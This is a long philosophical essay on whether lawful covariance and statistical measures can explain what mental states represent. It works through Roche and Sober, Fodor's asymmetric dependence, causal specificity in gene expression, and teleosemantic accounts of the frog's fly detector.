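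Dogs produce many different images, so "dog" may have a higher backward probability than any one of them. Suppose the doggish image is really two, a side view and a front view, and each is present for half of R's occurrences. Each view then has a backward probability of 0.5, which is below the dog's 0.6. Roche and Sober reply to a similar idea from an anonymous referee that ranking by backward probability still fails to solve the disjunction problem, and that "side view or front view" may still rank above "dog". In this example, the disjunction has a backward probability of 1. Splitting the image does not help with forward probabilities either, because P(R|dog) is then an average over all the images that dogs produce, and at least one of those images must have a forward probability at least as high as the average.

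The hybrids fail for related reasons. If a feature has to rank first in both directions, "dog" doesn't qualify, because "dog or fox" has the higher backward probability. If ranking first in either direction is enough, both "dog" and "dog or fox" qualify.

### Three ways out

Roche and Sober consider whether a theory could avoid these problems by claiming less. A theory that gave only a sufficient condition for having a certain content could never rule out "dog or fox", because a state can fail a sufficient condition for a content and still have that content. If the theories are changed to give only a necessary condition, they solve exactly the same problems as before.

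They also try other statistical measures. In the dusk example, R's Pearson correlation coefficient, which can run from −1 to 1, is 0.65 with dogs and 0.95 with the image. Its average mutual information is 0.30 bits with dogs and 0.77 bits with the image. The dog affects R only through the image, and a theorem called the *data processing inequality* shows that in any such chain R cannot carry more information about the dog than about the image. Roche and Sober prove that the correlation is also higher for the image in every such chain.

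The response they find promising is to change the measure of how strongly R supports a hypothesis. The obvious measure is P(X|R) − P(X), the amount by which R raises the probability of X. This is 0.40 for a dog and 0.68 for the image. Roche and Sober square both terms:

P(X|R)² − P(X)²

With the squares, they find one set of probabilities on which the intended content scores higher than the disjunction. On another set, it scores higher than the nearer cause, by 0.393 to 0.377. The theory therefore solves both problems in their lenient sense.

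It does not do so in the dusk example, where "dog" scores 0.32 and "dog or fox" scores 0, but the image scores 0.90. Even the good result for "dog or fox" depends on the table containing only dogs and foxes, so that a fox makes R less probable than average. If we add 900 meetings with bushes, which never set off R, the overall probability of R drops from 0.3 to 0.03, and a fox now makes R more probable than average. "Dog" then scores 0.36 and "dog or fox" scores 0.99. Roche and Sober prove that the disjunction always scores higher when both animals make R more probable.

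They admit that the measure looks strange, and ask why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them. They hope that a better measure exists, and compare the search to the programme of explaining the traits of organisms by natural selection, which biologists would be foolish to abandon because it had not yet explained a particular trait. This is reasonable advice to researchers, but a formula chosen only because it gave the right answer about dogs would not explain why the state is about dogs.

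Statistics might be evidence of content even if they do not determine it. In their companion paper *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober separate the question of what makes a state mean "dog" from the question of what would be evidence that it does. They address the second question with the Akaike Information Criterion, which balances a model's fit to the data against its number of adjustable parameters. A simple model on which an animal sometimes makes mistakes can predict better than a complicated one on which it never does.

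They also show how natural selection could favour error. Suppose an animal's only belief about small dark objects is "fly or pellet". It is never wrong about them, but it eats both. If pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does forty times as much harm as eating a fly does good, an animal that tries to tell them apart can do better even if it is wrong 99 percent of the time, because it avoids eating 1 percent of the pellets it meets.

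### Fodor's relation between laws

Jerry Fodor's theory, first published in 1987, adds something that none of these rankings includes. Dogs cause R and foxes also cause R, but foxes do so only because dogs do. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, R means "dog" if

1. it is a law that dogs cause R;
2. if anything else causes R, this depends on the fact that dogs cause R, and not the other way round;
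3. the dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

These laws can have exceptions, like the laws of geology. To test for the dependence, we imagine breaking each law in turn. If dogs no longer set off R, foxes presumably wouldn't either. But if foxes no longer set off R, perhaps because the animal had learned to recognise them, dogs still would. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, restates this in terms of *possible worlds*, meaning ways things could have been. There must be a world in which only dogs cause R, and it must be more like the actual world than any world in which something else causes R and dogs don't.

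This seems to give the right answer about the bees, even though both probabilities are 0.6. If bees did not set off the predator's state, hoverflies would not either, because they set it off by looking like bees. If the predator learned to recognise hoverflies, it would still avoid bees.

The theory also allows a thought to be caused by something that is neither what it represents nor mistaken for it. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows, and a question can make someone think of an animal that is not there. Such questions are a problem for theories that use forward probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a small child think of a pig more reliably than a real pig does. On Rupert's theory, the child's term PIG might then refer to the question. Fodor can reply that the question causes PIG only because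 pigs do.

Fodor added condition 3 because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at food, and later at a bell it has often heard at mealtimes. The bell came to have this effect only because food already had it, but salivating is not a thought about food. Fodor requires the dependence to hold now, so that if the basic law stopped holding, the others would stop holding at once.

### Whether the dependence is really asymmetric

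Cummins, in *Covariance II*, argues that no single way of breaking the laws gives Fodor the asymmetry. Mice have a mousey look, and the look causes a certain state. Shrews cause the same state because they have the same look. Fodor needs the first of these statements to be true and the second to be false:

- If mice did not cause the state, shrews would not.
- If shrews did not cause the state, mice would not.

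If we break the link between the look and the state, neither animal causes the state, and both statements are true. If we instead break the link between one animal and the look, so that either mice or shrews stop looking mousey, the other animal still causes the state, and both statements are false. To make one statement true and the other false, we have to break a different link for each animal. Cummins admits that Fodor could write this into the definition, but doubts that anything so contrived could be why the state means "mouse".

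A defender of Fodor's theory might say that we should judge each statement by the smallest change that would make its "if" clause true. For shrews, that change could be learning to tell them from mice. Cummins replies that people may be unable to learn this, and that finding out about shrews might only make them unsure about both animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade when no one could tell them apart. Whatever stopped one from causing the thought of jade would also have stopped the other. Fodor's theory therefore helps with the bees only if the predator could learn to tell hoverflies from bees. If the mimicry is too good for that, the dependence runs both ways, and Fodor's theory does no better than Usher's.

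Cummins also imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and one child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Cummins argues that her state means "mouse" because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse. But she responds to shrews because of that purpose, and she would respond to mice because she practised on shrews. Fodor would answer with condition 3, under which only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this answer ad hoc.

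Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, raises similar doubts about words. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. If pretenders stopped causing people to say it, the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who can always tell pretenders from real soldiers. Putnam replies that such people would be very unlike us, and that their knowledge would presuppose a language that already refers to things.

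Putnam also imagines a word, "superbillionaire", for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few superbillionaires hide their wealth and avoid the word, they might never cause anyone to use it, but it would still refer to them. Fodor could exclude words that people introduce by definition. But Putnam objects that one must first interpret the language to find out which words those are, and Fodor wanted to explain reference without doing that.

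### The retinal image again

Fodor's theory also faces the distality problem. Dogs cause R only by producing images on the retina, so if the images did not cause R, dogs would not. But if dogs came to look different, the old images would still cause R. Given this asymmetry, the theory seems to imply that R represents the image rather than the dog.

Fodor replies, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that no definite set of images or other stimuli can play this role. Someone who knows enough about cows can recognise one from a glimpse, a sound or a smell, and with the right background beliefs almost any stimulus could make a person think of a cow. The nearer cause would therefore have to be an endless disjunction of stimuli, and Fodor does not allow a simple mental symbol to mean that. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge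 Fodor's reasons for thinking the theory avoids such contents. Boghossian also has doubts about the reply, but accepts it for the sake of argument and treats the theory as comparing only distal causes.

The reply is most plausible for people, who can infer a cow from almost anything. It is less plausible for an animal with a small, fixed set of triggers, because someone could list them. The reply may also undermine the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if many stimuli connect dogs to R, there may be no basic law. If dogs came to look, sound and smell different and so stopped causing R, the old stimuli would still cause it. And if one stimulus stopped causing R, dogs would still cause it through the others. Neither law depends on the other, so condition 2 fails and the theory does not give R the content "dog".

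### Where the dependence comes from

Fodor criticised earlier theories for assuming that there are circumstances in which only dogs could cause R. Fodor thought any realistic theory must allow for thoughts caused by other thoughts. Boghossian argues that Fodor's own theory needs such circumstances too. Suppose that in every nearby possible world where dogs cause R, either foxes or wolves also cause it. Then nothing shows that the basic cause is dogs rather than the more complicated "dogs together with foxes, or dogs together with wolves". Ruling out the more complicated cause requires a world in which dogs alone cause R, and Fodor would have to describe that world without assuming what R means.

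Another difficulty is that electrodes or drugs could produce R, a pattern of activity in nerve cells, whether or not dogs did. Their effect would not depend on dogs, so condition 2 would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost any brain state could be produced in this way, in which case the theory would rarely apply.

Several philosophers have also asked why foxes' ability to set off a pattern of nerve activity should depend on dogs' ability to do so. Fodor cannot give the natural answer, that R means "dog" and the animal mistakes foxes for dogs, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. In the case of the bees, we can explain the dependence without mentioning meaning. Bees sting, so predators came to avoid anything that looks like a bee, including hoverflies. That explanation relies on the history of the response and on how avoiding bees benefits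 the predator, neither of which appears in Fodor's three conditions.

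## Genes and their products: the same covariance in ordinary causal explanation

To make a protein, a cell copies the sequence of a gene into a molecule of RNA. In animals and plants, it then usually *splices* the copy, cutting out some stretches and joining the rest. The remaining sequence determines the order in which the cell links amino acids into a protein. If someone changes the gene, the protein usually changes too.

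This covariance is lawful, runs from cause to effect, and is much more reliable than the link between dogs and the firing of some nerve cells. Biologists even call it information. If covariance of this kind makes a brain state represent a dog, why doesn't an RNA copy represent its gene?

### What Crick meant by "information"

In 1958 Francis Crick wrote that information can pass into protein but cannot get out again. By "information" he meant the exact order of the bases in DNA or RNA, or of the amino acids in a protein. A cell also needs energy and raw materials to make a protein, but Crick thought the essential problem was how the cell joins the amino acids in the right order.

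Stotz and Griffiths, in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, describe letters that Crick wrote forty years later to the philosopher Gregory Morgan. Crick had been thinking of Morse code, not Claude Shannon's information theory, from which mutual information comes. He used "information" as a convenient shorthand for a causal effect and did not mean that genes are about anything.

Developmental biologists use the word "information" in a similar way. When one tissue in an embryo affects how its neighbour develops, they call the effect *instructive* if the first tissue largely determines which path the neighbour takes, and *permissive* if it only triggers a change the neighbour was already prepared for. Only instructive effects are supposed to carry information. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that biologists often speak of information when a cause has fine control over its effect.

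### Measuring control

Woodward's name for this kind of control is *causal specificity*. In the ideal case, each setting of the cause produces its own value of the effect, and nothing else produces that value. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure how close a real cause comes to this. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause C and the values of its effect E:

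I(do(C); E) = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

H(E) is the *entropy* of E, the uncertainty about E, in bits, before we know how someone has set C. H(E | do(C)) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know.

Suppose a switch turns a lamp on or off, and we set it each way half the time. Before we know the setting, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on. Learning the setting removes that uncertainty, so the switch has a specificity of 1 bit. A dial with four settings, each giving a different brightness, has a specificity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits if we use the settings equally often. If two of the settings gave one brightness and the other two gave another, the specificity would be only 1 bit.

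Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only once we assign probabilities to the settings of the cause. If we leave the dial at one setting 97 percent of the time and use each of the other three 1 percent, its specificity is about 0.24 bits, much less than the switch's.

Calcott explains that mutual information usually measures association, but on a causal graph it can measure how much changing one variable lets us control another. A barometer's readings share information with storms but have zero specificity for them. The measure also has a direction, since turning the dial changes the lamp's brightness but covering the lamp to dim it does not turn the dial. Outside biology, Simoes (2024) studies causal versions of entropy and information gain for use in machine learning.

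Apart from the "do", this is the average mutual information that we calculated for the animal at dusk. Suppose an experimenter shows the animal a dog 20 percent of the time and a fox 80 percent of the time, and each sets off R as often as before. The specificity of the experimenter's choice for R is 0.30 bits, the same figure as in the first table. Usher's theory compares the pointwise values that make up this average, and it too requires causation. So the numbers that are supposed to determine what R is about also measure how much control the choice between dog and fox gives over R.

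### DNA, polymerase and splicing

Griffiths and colleagues applied their measure to a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which a cell builds a protein. They compared the gene's coding sequence with other causes of the RNA. Philosophers of biology had long argued about whether DNA is special among these causes, since a cell also needs others, such as RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the gene.

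*Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* sets out the case for DNA. Changing the gene could produce any chain of amino acids of a given length. Changing the polymerase affects whether and how fast the cell makes the protein, but not the order of its amino acids. If each of 300 positions in a gene can independently hold any of four bases with equal probability, the gene has a specificity of 600 bits for its RNA copy. The polymerase has a specificity of at most 1 bit if it can only be present or absent.

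Splicing complicates this. Suppose a gene can have four sequences, a cell can splice its RNA copy in two ways, and each of the eight combinations gives a different product. If all eight are equally likely, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about the product. Setting the gene's sequence removes 2 of those bits, so the sequence has a specificity of 2 bits. Setting the splicing removes 1 bit, so splicing has a specificity of 1 bit.

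But the cells of a single body normally all have the same version of the gene. When we explain why a liver cell and a nerve cell make different products from it, the sequence does not vary, so its specificity is 0 bits, while splicing still has 1 bit. Both answers are correct because they use different probabilities for the sequence.

Some coding regions yield thousands of different products. Cells can also edit RNA by inserting, deleting or replacing single nucleotides. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that biological information is spread across many molecules, and that some of it comes from outside the organism. Biologists can argue about how much of it is in DNA without asking what a gene or a protein represents.

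### The objection from ubiquity

In a reply to Rupert, the philosopher Nicholas Shea observes that covariance is "central to causal explanation throughout the sciences". A theory that explains content by lawful probabilities therefore has to identify what is special about representation. Shea calls Usher's theory a promising attempt. The objection behind the remark runs as follows:

1. Every cause covaries by law with its effects.
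2. Most causes and effects represent nothing.
3. So covarying by law with something is not enough to make a state a representation.

The first premise follows almost directly from the interventionist account of causation. If C causes E, at least two settings of C make a difference to E. As long as both settings have nonzero probability, C and E are dependent under intervention, so their mutual information is above zero. Stotz and Griffiths make the same point about their own measure, on which every cause has at least a little specificity for its effect.

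Artiga and Sebastián compare carrying information to having a weight or being an object, properties too common to distinguish representations from everything else. Their objection would stand even if Usher's theory always assigned the right content, because a perfect rule for deciding whether a representation is about dogs or foxes would still not determine which states are representations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is a serious problem. If a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean "dog", then a state that meets them has its meaning because it meets them, and there is nothing further to explain. That follows if the conditions are sufficient, but the objection is that they aren't, because countless ordinary causes and effects meet them without meaning anything. A theorist can avoid this objection by applying the conditions only to mental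 representations, but then the theory no longer explains what makes something a mental representation.

### Accepting that representation is everywhere

One could reject the second premise. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, argues that every event with stable correlations has content, and considers this "a feature, not a bug". On Isaac's theory, the content of an event is a list of how much it raises or lowers the probability of every other event, measured by pointwise mutual information. The list for smoke has large positive numbers for fire, danger and low visibility, and perhaps a large negative number for a thunderstorm.

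Isaac supports the theory with work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who built such lists for words by counting which other words occur near them. Of the many ways they tried to represent the counts, lists like Isaac's, but with the negative numbers replaced by zeros, did best on tasks such as choosing synonyms. This is good evidence that correlations can capture something about what words mean, but weaker evidence that they create meaning, because people had already given the words their meanings by using them.

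Isaac offers the theory as an account of natural meaning, the kind that smoke and tree rings have. Even if we accept it, the difference between the tree stump and the forester's record remains unexplained. If smoke appears without fire, it has still raised the probability of fire by the stated amount, and nothing on its list is false. Isaac suggests that errors might arise when the statistics behind a sign are unstable. But a change in climate could disturb the statistics behind tree rings without making the stump mistaken about anything.

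Isaac's distinction between a sign and what it signifies seems more useful. Smoke is usually a sign of fire, but someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door may take them as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening it. The correlation is the same in both cases. For Isaac, dividing events into signs and things signified makes sense only when organisms detect some events and respond to others. This view allows content to be everywhere, but it explains the narrower phenomenon by organisms' use of correlations, which requires more than covariance.

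### Requiring the best match

Usher's two conditions require the state and the feature each to be the other's best match, which is stricter than requiring some mutual information between them. This excludes many pairs, such as wakefulness and predators.

Ordinary causal relations can also meet Usher's conditions, because causes can match their effects extremely well. For example, a gene's RNA copy before splicing is much more probable given that gene's sequence than given any other sequence, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 also holds, because the sequence is more probable given this copy than given a copy of another gene. The finished protein is a worse sign of the gene's exact sequence than the copy is, since different sequences can specify the same amino acids. Under Usher's conditions, then, the copy represents the gene, and each level of the lamp's brightness represents a setting of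 the dial for the same reason. The closer a causal relation comes to Woodward's ideal of specificity, the more easily it satisfies both conditions.

Apart from exact ties, every causal system, whether a kettle or a brain, has at least one representation under the requirement. The cause and effect with the most pointwise mutual information in the system meet both conditions, because no other cause has as much with that effect and no other effect has as much with that cause.

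Ranking states under condition 2 could not tell us which ones are representations if the rivals must themselves be representations, as Artiga and Sebastián word it at one point. A kettle would then have no suitable states to compare, but we would need to know which states are representations before making the comparison.

### Restricting the claim to cognitive systems

Usher set out to explain concepts and presumably did not mean the theory to apply to objects such as kettles. One could therefore accept the objection's conclusion and say that covariance determines content only inside a cognitive system.

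Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, develops a position of this kind. Rupert takes no stand on whether representation in general is everywhere, and asks only what makes a state a *mental* representation. Three conditions must hold:

- The state belongs to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly because of what it covaries with. For example, a state that a causal theory takes to be about cows makes a difference to what the animal does about cows.
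- Its role depends on distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. One of Rupert's examples is backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks by adjusting their connections to reduce errors. Another is combining a series of steps that solved past problems into a single rule.

RNA copies and lamps fail the first condition, so Rupert's account gives a much more sensible boundary than the best-match requirement. But it may be too narrow, because both of Rupert's examples of cognitive processing involve learning, and an alarm response present from birth might not qualify.

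All three conditions go beyond covariance. Rupert would not regard this as a defeat, because the aim is to show that causal theories of content can work as part of a larger account. But Rupert has to concede that covariance alone does not answer the status question. As Artiga and Sebastián say, a theory that combines information with something else can explain why a state is a representation, but the explanation comes from what was added.

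The second condition, use, is also partly causal. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott and Griffiths discuss the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of how signals evolve. They argue that signals cannot help to explain their own origin just by carrying information about acts. The signals must also make a difference to the acts, and causal specificity can measure how much. But an RNA copy makes a difference too, since the cell builds a protein from it. The cell builds the protein using the same sequence that carries information about the gene, just as the pattern of the friend's knock both carried the information and caused the belief. So if use is what separates a thought from an RNA copy, it has to mean more than having an effect through the property that carries the information.

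Restricting the claim to cognitive systems would also be circular if a cognitive system were defined as one that processes representations. Rupert avoids this by starting from the intelligent behaviour that cognitive scientists want to explain. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the problem often returns in a less obvious form. According to Wu, the main theories cannot explain how a physical system first comes to have representations without relying at some step on concepts that apply only to systems that already have them. Dretske's account of learning, for example, assumes a system already organised so that a state can acquire a role.

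This assumption seems harmless if we can describe the organisation in terms of connections and rewards. A network of nerve cells can have connections that learning will strengthen before any of its states is about anything. Wu's standard for representation is more demanding than Usher's because it requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. The 99 false alarms in the rustling grass would then be misrepresentations only if something in the animal treated them as failures, and we cannot tell from Usher's probabilities whether anything does.

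### Whether genes carry meaning

Some biologists and philosophers think that genes represent something, and would not accept them as examples of mere causation. In 2000 the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that genes carry information in a sense close to meaning, because natural selection has shaped them to produce particular results. On such a view, error would be possible, because an organism's development could fail to follow an instruction that a gene carries.

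Griffiths replied that the same reasoning would give meaning to many things other than genes, since natural selection also shapes other factors that parents pass on. Godfrey-Smith held that genes code for the order of amino acids but not for the traits of the whole organism. Shea has defended a version of the view that genes carry meaning, in which a gene can carry information about the surroundings that favoured it and natural selection helps turn that information into content.

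Stotz and Griffiths report that the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar proposed a different extra requirement, that genetic information involve arbitrariness as well as specificity. The word "cat" could have meant cow, and similarly, a cell with different adaptor molecules would match the same RNA to different amino acids. By contrast, the laws of chemistry determine which RNA a stretch of DNA will produce. On Sarkar's view, therefore, the step from RNA to protein involves genetic information but the step from DNA to RNA does not.

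Stotz and Griffiths answer that Crick applied the word to both steps, and that arbitrariness is common in cells because it is useful. The biologist Jacques Monod had pointed out that some bacteria make an enzyme for digesting certain sugars when those sugars are present, although no law of chemistry connects what the enzyme does with what triggers its production. A protein connects the two by responding to the sugar and controlling the enzyme's gene. Since evolution can alter such proteins, it can connect almost any signal to almost any response.

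Arbitrariness does not answer the status question either. An electrician could have wired the switch to a different lamp, so its connection to this lamp is arbitrary, but the lamp does not represent the switch.

An example that Stotz and Griffiths take from research on rats shows that the causal facts can leave open whether something has meaning. How much a mother rat licks and grooms her pup depends partly on how stressful her surroundings are. The licking changes serotonin levels in the pup's brain, which changes the activity of a protein that controls certain genes. This alters chemical marks on the gene for a stress-hormone receptor, and so changes how much of the receptor the pup makes. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that the pup's surroundings supply some of the information that builds it, where "information" means specific causal control. Someone who thinks that natural selection can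 turn information into meaning might say that the marks represent a dangerous world. The two sides could agree about every probability in the chain and the result of every possible intervention on it, and still disagree about whether the marks mean anything.

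## The frog's fly detector: whether having a function makes the difference

Many philosophers think that covariance becomes representation when a state has the *function* of covarying with something. A part's function is what it is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and thumps, but only pumping is its function, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A diseased heart keeps this function even when it pumps badly. Similarly, a brain state with the function of occurring when a fly is near would misrepresent if it occurred without one. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic*, from the Greek word for purpose, and their favourite example is the frog.

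### What sets off the cells

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. The experimenters moved a magnet over the outside to drag small objects across the inside, through the fibre's receptive field, which is the patch of the scene it responds to.

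They found four main kinds of fibre and called one "net convexity detectors". These fire when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees wide, moves into the receptive field, and they keep firing if it stops there. They do not respond to changes in general lighting or to a long straight edge. When the experimenters moved in a dark square slightly wider than the receptive field, a fibre stayed silent if an edge entered first but responded well if a corner did. The fibres responded better to jerky movement than to smooth movement.

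The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the frog. The fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when a magnet moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when the object was stuck to the picture and moved with it.

Lettvin and colleagues named each kind of fibre after the quality that excites it most, a rule close to Usher's condition 1. But they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", which suggests a different content. A frog will starve among food that does not move, but it will leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect or worm, including a dangled bit of meat. Philosophers have proposed "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food" as the content of the firing, and the choice determines which firings are mistakes.

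| What sets off the cells | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | true | true | true |
| A poisonous fly | true | true | false |
| A dangled bit of dark meat | true | false | true |
| A rolling lead pellet | true | false | false |

Condition 1 favours the first candidate. If 100 flies come within reach but only 60 are moving, and the cells respond to 90 percent of small dark moving things of any sort, the probability of firing is 0.9 given a small dark moving thing and only 0.54 given a fly.

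However, the stimulus that excites a cell most may be a poor guide to what the cell is for. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) describes an artificial neural network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the "edge detectors" in visual cortex. But when Lehky and Sejnowski analysed what these units contributed to the network, the units seemed to be extracting the curvature of surfaces rather than finding edges.

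### Why the wiring exists

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* starts from what a state does. Applied to a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on, Dretske's account has four steps.

1. The rat has an inner state, C, that *indicates* the light. For Dretske this means that, given certain fixed background conditions, C occurs only if the light is on.
2. At first C has no influence on bar pressing. The rat presses the bar now and then, and gets food if the light happens to be on.
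3. The food strengthens the connection from C to pressing. It does so because C indicates the light. If C had occurred at random, pressing in response to it would seldom have paid.
4. Learning has now recruited C to control pressing because of what C indicates, and this gives C the function of indicating the light. If an electrode later sets off C in the dark, C misrepresents the light as being on.

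The third step is Dretske's main addition to a theory of covariance. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, explains it by comparison with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement, and explains why the cursor moves when it does. The hardware and programming are *structuring causes*, and explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of changing the volume. In the rat, C triggers the press, and a neuroscientist can describe how without mentioning content. But C's covariance with the light is part of the reason the rat is wired so that C leads to pressing and not to scratching.

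Natural selection can recruit states too. Presumably, frogs whose convexity detectors controlled their tongues ate better and left more offspring. Dretske agrees that such cells have functions, but denies that their content explains what an individual frog does. Selection explains why frogs today have this wiring, but an individual frog's cells connect to its tongue because of its genes and development. Dretske holds that content explains an individual's behaviour only if the individual learned the connection.

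Functions can also keep content stable where Usher's theory lets it switch from "bee" to "hoverfly". If the predator's state controls avoidance because bees sting, that history stays the same when hoverflies become better mimics, and a predator that avoids a hoverfly still makes a mistake.

Dretske cannot easily claim this advantage, because indication requires certainty. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. The frog example shows one difficulty. If 20 percent of the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were drifting seeds, then the cells never indicated flies, so selection cannot have recruited them for indicating flies. The natural repair is to let selection recruit a state because it raises the probability of something. Snapping at every small dark thing could help the frog survive even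 if most were seeds, provided that a wasted snap does little harm. But the cells raised the probability of many things, including flies, food and wings, so the function now has to determine which of these the firing is about.

### Users and makers of the signal

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by looking at its *consumer*, meaning whatever uses the signal. In the frog, the consumers are the systems that aim the tongue and swallow what it catches. On her view, the content is the condition that had to hold when using the signal helped earlier frogs survive. That condition was food in front of the frog, and whether the food was dark made no difference to its nutritional value, so the content is roughly "food there". The signal need not have been right often, as long as its successes explain why frogs still have it.

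Karen Neander bases the signal's content on the function of its *producer*, the visual system that makes it. On Neander's view, selection shaped this system to fire in response to things with a certain size, shade and motion, so the firing means "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Misrepresentation requires something to go wrong in the visual system itself. Neander's example is the toad, which hunts in much the same way. After damage to one part of the brain, a toad will snap at large moving objects that it would normally avoid, and Neander counts this as a misrepresentation.

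According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neander's book deals only with perception, leaving out beliefs and desires. Neander argues that scientists often work out how normal vision operates by studying people with brain damage, and that this requires a notion of function that allows for malfunction. Neander answers the distality problem by arguing that the visual system responds to retinal images as a means of responding to things outside, not the other way round, so the content is the thing outside.

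Usher borrows an example from Neander against consumer-based theories. If content depends on what benefits the consumer, a male hoverfly that chases an infertile female misrepresents her, which is hard to believe. Usher adds that a frog might be able to tell flies from mosquitoes. If it eats both, and its signals for the two serve the same purpose for the systems that use them, a consumer-based theory seems unable to give the signals different contents.

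Evolutionary history may not settle which theory is right. In an online discussion that began with Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Ryder argued that a visual system for tracking objects represents objects rather than "undetached parts of objects", because the most natural explanation of why selection favoured it mentions objects. Aizawa replied that snapping at moving black dots often gets a frog a fly, which explains why the habit evolved even if the eye represents only dots. Similarly, primates may have evolved their colour vision to find fruit, while representing only red, roundish things that were usually fruit.

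Aizawa's point seems correct. Millikan and Neander can agree on everything that happened to ancestral frogs and still disagree about which part's function determines the content. A vision scientist studying how the eye sorts stimuli has reason to prefer Neander's answer, while someone explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive has reason to prefer Millikan's. Functions allow for misrepresentation, but in the frog's case they leave at least two answers to what the detector represents.

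### The firing pin

Millikan holds that a flow of adrenaline represents a situation that calls for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for such a situation. Morgan finds it unclear why preparing the body is any more a representational job than filtering the blood. Kidneys have a function and can fail at it, but we can explain what they do without representations.

William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, developed this worry into a general challenge. He asks us to imagine a biologist who says that a structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says that it absorbs a chemical. The structure may be important, but it sounds more like a sponge than a pump. Similarly, a scientist who says that a state is a representation should be able to say what it does that makes it one. Ramsey calls this the *job description challenge*.

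Whether having a function makes the fly detector a representation is a version of the status question, which Ramsey separates from the content question with the example of a compass. The needle carries information about north, and not about the weather, because its position depends on magnetic north. But it serves as a representation because someone consults it to find the way. A theory of the mind cannot rely on a little person in the brain who consults the cells, so it needs another account of what it is to use them as representations.

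A gun's firing pin seems to show that meeting Dretske's conditions is not enough to make something a representation. *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011) sets out the argument. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and gunmakers install it for that reason, so it meets the conditions. Yet to explain how the gun fires, we only have to say that the pin passes the effect of the trigger on to the cartridge. Ramsey calls such a part a causal relay and thinks that most of the "detectors" in neuroscience are relays too. The frog's cells could be relays between eye and tongue. An RNA copy may also meet Dretske's conditions, if natural selection preserved the copying machinery because its copies match the genes.

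Ramsey thinks it is a mistake to assume that if something is in a system because it carries information, its function must be to carry information. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. They rely on how the shadow's position depends on the sun's, but their purpose is to keep cool. The same shadow would function as a representation if someone used it to tell the time.

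Ramsey accepts some inner representations, such as maps and models, because a system can use their structure in place of the structure of the world. One of Ramsey's examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car can follow an S-shaped road. Ramsey objects to theories that keep the word "representation" for parts that are not used in this way, much as Copernicus kept the solid spheres that carried the stars in the older astronomy, although the stars no longer had to revolve.

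### Whether the frog's cells are more than relays

Sprevak answers that a detector may be part of a larger model. A cell that responds to edges does little by itself, but it can contribute to an animal's model of its surroundings. Its activity can then stand in for an edge when the animal works out what to do. If this explains why the animal succeeds, we have as much reason to call the cell a representation as we do any part of a map. This argument is more convincing for a monkey's visual cortex than for a frog, whose cells might affect little besides hunting.

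For Dretske, a state becomes a representation of F by controlling movements whose success depends on F, and Morgan points out that Ramsey's tree does not meet this requirement. A frog's snap succeeds only if there is something to catch, whereas someone sitting in the shade is not trying to do anything about the sun's position. The requirement rules out the gun less clearly. A gun works properly only if it fires when someone has pulled the trigger, so the success of the firing pin's movement does depend on the trigger having been pulled.

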